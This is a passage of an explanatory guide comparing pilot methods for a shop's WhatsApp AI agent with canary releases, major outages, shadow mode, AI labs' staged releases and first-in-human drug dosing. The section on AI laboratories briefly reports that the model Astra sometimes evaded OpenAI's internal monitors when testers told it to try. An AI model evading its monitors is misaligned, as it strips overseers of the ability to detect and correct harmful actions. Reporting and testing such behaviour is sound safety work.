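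One message could be enough to ask for a customer's agreement: "We're trying out an AI assistant with a few customers and still checking its answers. Would you like to use it? You can ask for a person at any time." A message sent at nine in the evening should add that a person won't be available until morning.

Asking customers to agree makes the results harder to interpret. If the shop invites 200 randomly chosen customers and 60 accept, those 60 may be more patient or more comfortable with AI than the rest. This matters little if the agent will remain optional after release, because it will serve the kind of people who say yes. If the shop plans to use the agent for everyone, it needs other evidence about the 140 who didn't accept, perhaps from replaying old questions.

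Though the law doesn't require it, the shop could also borrow from Article 61 by letting customers leave the test whenever they like and ask staff to recheck anything the agent has told them. Consent would be easy to document, since a "yes" on WhatsApp is dated and the customer keeps a copy on their phone.

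## How the practice compares with other phased releases

Software engineers, AI laboratories and medical researchers also try new things on a small group first. Their methods differ in what they limit, which harm they guard against, how quickly that harm appears, whether it can be undone, and who decides whether to continue.

The boot shop's pilot limits how many customers can get a wrong answer. The shop fears that someone will believe a wrong message and act on it. The mistake may go unnoticed for days or weeks, and the shop can correct the message but can't count on recalling it. A manager at the shop decides whether to let the agent write to more people.

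### Canary and ring releases

A *canary release* gives a software change to a small share of traffic first and compares it with the rest. The name comes from the caged birds that miners took underground, because gas overcame a canary before it overcame a person. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, calls the part that gets the change "the canary" and the remainder "the control". A simple version works like this:

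1. Send 5% of requests to the new version.
2. Count the failed requests separately for the canary and the control.
3. If the canary fails much more often, withdraw the new version or call an engineer.
4. If the two are similar, raise the share and compare them again.

Suppose the new version fails 20% of its requests. If the company releases it to everyone, a fifth of all requests fail. If only 5% of requests go to it, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. Far fewer users are affected, but the fault is easy to miss because a 1% failure rate may look like normal variation. The company can detect it by measuring each version separately, since the failure rate is 20% for the new version and almost zero for the old one.

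The boot shop could similarly use the customers whom staff still answer as its control group. If 8% of the agent's customers have to write in again about the same problem, compared with 3% of the staff's customers, the agent is probably doing worse. For a fair comparison, the shop has to choose the agent's customers at random and compare both groups over the same days. Google warns against replacing the old system completely and comparing the results before and after, because people use a service differently on a Monday than at the weekend. If the shop compared the agent's results in December with its staff's results in November, the difference would mostly reflect the effect of Christmas on customers.

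Even a random control can mislead if the two groups share a resource. When the agent passes difficult chats to the boot shop's staff, other customers wait longer for those staff. Ratings may then fall in both groups, and the comparison will show no difference. Google therefore recommends also checking fixed targets, which here could include the shop's one-hour limit on waiting for a person.

Google also advises running a canary for slow work, such as video encoding, for at least as long as one job takes. If the system promises a delivery, the job lasts until the parcel arrives. If it answers a question about returns, the job could last a month, so a two-day pilot would be far too short.

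A *ring release* also expands in stages, but the company decides which groups go first. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other companies' websites, describes its use of the method in *Code Orange* (2025). New software handles traffic from Cloudflare's employees first, then from a growing share of customers, starting with those who pay nothing. Each team must define success and failure in advance, and the system can automatically restore the old version if a stage goes wrong.

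GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, leaves more of the decision to people. Under the checklist in GitLab's *[Experiment Rollout] phone_verification_for_low_risk_users*, staff try a feature on a test site, then turn it on for named groups or projects. The engineer on call and a release manager must both confirm before a general release. A single command turns the feature off.

A messaging pilot with an allowlist is closer to a ring than to a canary, because somebody chooses who is in it. 360dialog's advice to start with colleagues and then add friendly customers describes two rings. Choosing the members lets a company start with people who can tolerate a fault, but its judgment of who they are may be self-serving. For example, a charity that uses Cloudflare's free service could suffer more from an hour offline than a large company would.

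The boot shop could instead arrange its rollout rings by topic. The agent might answer questions about opening hours in the first week, delivery dates in the second and returns in the third, with refunds left to staff. The same customer could then be in the pilot when asking about opening hours but not when asking for a refund.

Canary releases seem to work well for ordinary software, though much of the evidence comes from companies that use them. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report Waze's estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents at the navigation app, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovich worked at Waze and Chamley at Google, and the estimate depends on judging what would have happened without canary releases.

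### Three outages and the changes that skipped a stage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Between new versions, it sends out small files of patterns for detecting new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate.

The crash happened because the file's format called for 21 pieces of information but the software supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis — Channel File 291* (2024). Earlier files had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the last position, so the software never had to read the 21st item. One of the patterns in the July file required a particular value there, and the computer crashed when the software tried to read the missing item.

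CrowdStrike had released patterns of this type before without trouble, including three in April. The company's preliminary review, reposted by Publicnow (2024), lists those successes among the reasons for releasing the July file. They were poor evidence that the July file was safe, because none of the earlier files had used the faulty position. Similarly, 3,000 trouble-free conversations about British deliveries would be very weak evidence that the boot shop's first order to Ireland would go smoothly.

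CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released each set of patterns in stages. It now sends new patterns to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each release to collect data on crashes and false alarms. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive the patterns. Releasing to a canary group first would very probably have exposed the July fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent the relevant kind of notification.

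Google's outage in June 2025 is a harder case for supporters of staged rollout, because Google had used one. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a ticketing company that relies on Google's cloud services, reprints Google's incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the program that checks whether requests to those services are within the rules. It released the new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy. No such policy existed yet, so the fault did not appear in any region during the rollout.

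On 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because many programs restarted at once.

According to the report, a feature flag would have let Google catch the fault in staging, its test environment. This is plausible but not certain, since a flag alone wouldn't have supplied the blank policy that triggered the crash. But if a flag had still limited the feature to Google's internal projects on 12 June, the blank fields would have crashed the program for those projects and not for customers. Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to copy data gradually enough to notice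 problems.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began when the company changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The change filled an automatically generated file with duplicate entries. The file listed the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare's software could handle at most 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 reached servers across the network, the software failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

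A gradual rollout made this fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, and the database produced a new file every five minutes. The file was bad only when an updated part produced it. Each file went to the whole network at once, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers at first suspected an attack. The errors began at 11:28, and an automated test caught them three minutes later, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24.

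Cloudflare's list of fixes that day included more switches to turn features off across the network, but not staged rollout of configuration files. The company made staged rollout its main remedy after a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In both cases, it had released a setting or data file to the whole network within seconds, although it released software in stages. By spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that most internal configuration changes now went out gradually, with automatic reversal. It claims the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, and this claim is reasonable for a fault that causes obvious errors.

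All three outages began with a change to data or settings, which can break a program as badly as new code can. A careful pilot doesn't protect the boot shop from this. If the agent has served every customer well for six months and an employee then types the wrong returns period on the page it reads, every customer who asks about returns will get the wrong answer. If the shop still has the second WhatsApp number from its wider test, it can try important new text there first.

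### Why a crash is easier to notice than a wrong date

Cloudflare's November outage occurred while the company was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and a bad file broke both. The new version returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, a failure that a count of error pages would have missed. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people.

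A program can detect crashes and failed requests without a correct answer to compare against, and a working system has few of either. Google therefore prefers such signals in the first, smallest stage of a canary and leaves less clear-cut measures for later stages.

A wrong delivery date produces no such signal. The agent writes a fluent message, WhatsApp delivers it, the customer says thank you, and the software records no error. The mistake comes to light only if someone checks the message against the facts, or if the customer waits at home on the wrong day and then bothers to complain.

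If a new version of an ordinary program crashes on 20% of requests, the chance of at least one crash in the first ten requests is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, and the engineer sees it at once. If the boot shop's agent gives a wrong answer in 20% of chats and one misinformed customer in ten complains, only 2% of chats lead to a complaint. The chance of at least one complaint from the first ten chats is then 18%. The shop needs about 111 chats to raise that chance to 89%, and the complaint may come a week after the chat. An automatic canary that monitored only complaints would probably have moved on to the next stage by then.

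The shop can automatically detect some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. A program could compare the date in each message with the date in the order record and, if they differ, hold the message and alert staff. The shop could then count mismatches as an engineer counts crashes. The same check works for prices and the returns period. It doesn't catch accurate replies that answer the wrong question or errors in the record itself, so someone still has to read a sample of the chats.

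Software is also often easier to restore when a canary fails. Some companies keep the old system running beside the new one, which is called *blue/green deployment*, and can switch back by redirecting traffic. A person whose web page failed to load can then reload it. Some crashes are harder to repair, and CrowdStrike's customers had to fix many machines by hand. About 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update. But those customers at least knew which machines were broken, whereas a shop may never find out which of its customers believed a wrong date.

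### Shadow mode and per-message approval

In *shadow mode*, a business runs the system on real cases without sending its output to customers. An employee answers the boots customer's question as usual, while the agent receives a copy and its answer is only saved to a file. Google calls the same technique "traffic teeing" in ordinary software, after the T-shaped pipe that splits a flow in two.

Shadow mode can cover everyone who writes in. A live pilot with Meta's allowlist includes 20 of the boot shop's customers at a time, but a shadow test could include all 3,000 in a month, including rude customers, Polish speakers and people trying to trick the agent. This avoids much of the sample-size problem of small pilots. Staff can also compare a colleague's answer with the agent's answer to the same question, which is fairer than comparing answers to different customers.

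Replaying last month's questions has some of these advantages, but the order records may have changed since. In shadow mode, the agent looks up the order for the late boots at the same time as the employee, so both see the same records.

The main weakness of shadow mode is that nobody reacts to the agent. If it asks for an order number, the customer never sees the request. When she writes again, she is responding to the employee, so the agent is continuing a conversation in which someone else has already dealt with her first question. Shadow mode can't show whether she would have understood the agent, lost patience with it or asked for a person, whether the agent's messages would have arrived, or whether staff could manage the chats it handed over.

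A shadow system can also take real actions by accident. Google warns that artificial test traffic on a billing system might charge customers' credit cards, and that copied traffic can affect the live system if the test system shares data with it. If the boot shop gives the shadow agent its refund tool, the agent may refund £90 to a customer who never sees the message about it. The agent should be able to read orders during the test but not change anything.

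With per-message approval, customers receive the agent's messages only after a person has checked them. The corrections provide a useful record of the agent's errors. Suppose the boot shop's staff correct a wrong fact in 4 of 100 drafts. If they catch about half of such errors, the agent's real error rate is nearer 8%. In a live pilot, somebody has to read the chats afterwards to get this count, and by then customers have already received the wrong answers.

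Requiring staff approval also makes it harder to measure the agent's own performance. Customers may rate the service highly because staff rewrote the worst replies, so the ratings reflect the reviewer's work as well as the agent's. Response times show little about the agent's speed, because a draft written at nine in the evening isn't sent until the morning shift approves it. Corrections may fall because the agent is improving or because reviewers, who tend to approve without reading after seeing enough harmless drafts, have stopped checking. The shop can find out which by having a second employee recheck 50 approved messages.

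Only a live pilot shows what happens when the agent answers real customers without human review. It tests whether customers can reach a person when they ask for one, whether a quick answer satisfies them, and whether they come back the next day with the same problem. It makes sense to use the safer methods first and the live pilot only to test what they can't.

Intercom's *You control your customer experience, not AI* describes a similar phased release. Intercom sells customer service software, including an AI agent called Fin. Its own support team began with an AI assistant that suggested replies, which staff could edit before clicking "Approve". The company then tested Fin on a small group of customers it knew to be enthusiastic about AI and willing to give feedback. Intercom suggests that businesses can also limit an agent to certain topics, such as common questions, and recommends telling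 customers openly about the change.

Intercom is a vendor, and it wrote this account to reassure managers who worry about losing control of their service. It reports that the assistant helped staff clear their work much faster, but gives no error rates for either stage and no rule for moving from one to the next. The order of the stages is still sensible, provided that a randomly chosen group follows the enthusiasts before full release.

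### Staged release by AI laboratories

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, about twelve times the size of the first, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought even then that this was too cautious, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by today's standards.

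OpenAI was mainly worried about deliberate misuse of GPT-2, not about wrong answers to honest users. It also couldn't reverse a release, because it had no way to delete copies people had already downloaded. Each stage was therefore a chance to look for misuse before taking another permanent step.

OpenAI also began its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra with a limited group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 September that the initial group consisted of business customers, including those in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, and that OpenAI would open the model to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming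 days".

The wider group gets a version of Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. This restriction matters more for safety than the delay between the two groups, because a few days is too short a time to learn much about misuse. The staging was also partly logistical. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the limited start would help the company expand its computing capacity, since Astra is a very large model.

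A laboratory that fears misuse starts with users it trusts not to attack anyone, because a user with access could harm somebody else, perhaps by breaking into a hospital's computers. In the boot shop's pilot, the customers themselves are the likely victims, so the shop starts with customers for whom it can put things right if the agent fails them.

This changes what each organisation can learn from a first week without problems. If 20 ordinary customers get good answers, the shop has a little evidence about the next 20. OpenAI chose its trusted security teams for their honesty, so it learns almost nothing about what a criminal would do with Astra if 20 of those teams don't misuse it. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on hired testers who try to defeat the model's safeguards.

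The reason for the limits also affects how long they should last. The shop restricts its agent to find mistakes, and should remove the restriction once the agent is good enough. A laboratory may never want to give everyone some capabilities, since a model that is better at breaking into computers is more dangerous if misused. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions would also stop some businesses and agencies from doing legitimate work to fix their own security weaknesses.

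The contrast isn't perfect, because laboratories also worry about their models' own behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes protections against harmful cyber actions caused by misuse or *misalignment*, meaning that the model itself acts against its instructions or its users' wishes. OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. It found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, but could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try. The absence of alerts is weaker evidence of safe behaviour if the model can evade the monitors.

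Astra's business customers can run a pilot much closer to the boot shop's. OpenAI lets them restrict the model to approved websites and applications, require a person's approval before consequential actions, and then expand its use. These customers are limiting their own exposure to the model's mistakes, separately from OpenAI's decisions about misuse.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process is more formal than a boot shop's head of customer service reading 50 chats, but in both cases the organisation making the decision also wants the product released.

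### Dosing one volunteer before the rest

Researchers test a new drug on a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, before giving it to hundreds and then thousands of patients. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant for leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Doctors started the infusions about ten minutes apart.

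Within about 90 minutes, the men who had received the drug were becoming seriously ill. Their immune systems had reacted violently, and several organs began to fail. All six needed intensive care and survived. The group was tiny, but the doses were so close together that every man had received his before anyone understood what the drug was doing.

Later that year, a British expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended that researchers give such drugs to one volunteer at a time and observe each one before dosing the next. European regulators issued similar guidance in 2007. Some trials already did this, and the practice, which researchers call *sentinel dosing*, became more common after TGN1412. If the doctors had waited a day after the first infusion, one man would probably have become ill instead of six.

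The boot shop can copy this when its agent starts a conversation. If the agent has prepared 500 follow-up messages for three o'clock, the shop could send one to an employee's phone and one to a customer, check that each arrived once and contained the right order, and send the other 498 an hour later. This would catch a duplicate, a broken template or a missing name with almost no effort.

The length of the wait matters as much as the size of the group. Ten minutes was much too short for a reaction that took over an hour to develop. A shop makes the same mistake if it expands its pilot on Wednesday because nobody has complained about deliveries the agent promised for Friday.

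In some cases, a single volunteer is more informative than a single conversation. The trial drug TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so one dose would have been enough to reveal the danger. Sentinel messages can likewise reveal faults that affect every message, but they are nearly useless for finding rare ones. Drug trials have the same limitation, so they go on to larger groups.

Messaging pilots differ from drug trials in consent and independent review. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part after researchers explain the risks, whereas customers in a messaging pilot may not know it exists. A regulator and an ethics committee must also approve the trial before anyone receives a dose, and the company that hopes to sell the drug can't overrule them. No outside body has to approve the boot shop's pilot plan, and its chief executive can ignore the head of customer service.

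Consent and review also have limits. The TGN1412 volunteers had signed consent forms, and the British regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial, including its dosing plan. These steps made the trial more legitimate but did not make the plan safe. Reducing the number of people a bad drug could injure required a change in the dosing schedule.

An agent that answers questions about delivery dates doesn't need an ethics committee. A healthy volunteer in a drug trial takes a physical risk for no medical benefit, while the customer asking about boots wants an answer and will usually get a good one. Outside review is easier to justify for a pharmacy whose agent answers questions about doses, but a pharmacist with no stake in the project who reads the plan and a sample of the chats might provide much of the benefit.

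### The methods side by side

| Method | What it limits | Harm people fear | How fast the harm shows | Whether anyone can undo it | Who decides to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | The share of traffic that gets a software change | Crashes and failed or slow requests | Usually minutes | Often, by restoring the old version | Often a program, using limits that engineers set |
| Ring release | Which groups get the change, and in what order | The same, plus faults that affect only some groups | Minutes to days | Often, though crashed computers may need repair by hand | A program or release engineers |
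| Shadow mode | All output, since none reaches a customer | Wrong answers after a later launch | When staff check the answers | Nothing to undo, unless the system can take actions | The deploying business |
| Per-message approval | Messages that nobody has checked | A wrong message | Before sending, if the reviewer notices | Yes for a draft, not reliably once sent | A reviewer for each message, and a manager for ending the reviews |
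| Staged release by an AI laboratory | Access to a powerful model | Misuse, and harmful actions by the model itself | Possibly months, because attackers hide | The laboratory can cut off a model it hosts, but can't recall published copies or reverse an attack | The laboratory's leadership |
| First doses of a new drug | The number of people who receive it | Injury | Minutes to months | Sometimes, with treatment | Trial doctors and the drug company, under a plan that outside bodies approved |
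| Customer-messaging pilot | The number of people the agent can message | A wrong or unwanted message | Moments to weeks | The business can correct a message but can't count on recalling it | A manager at the deploying business |
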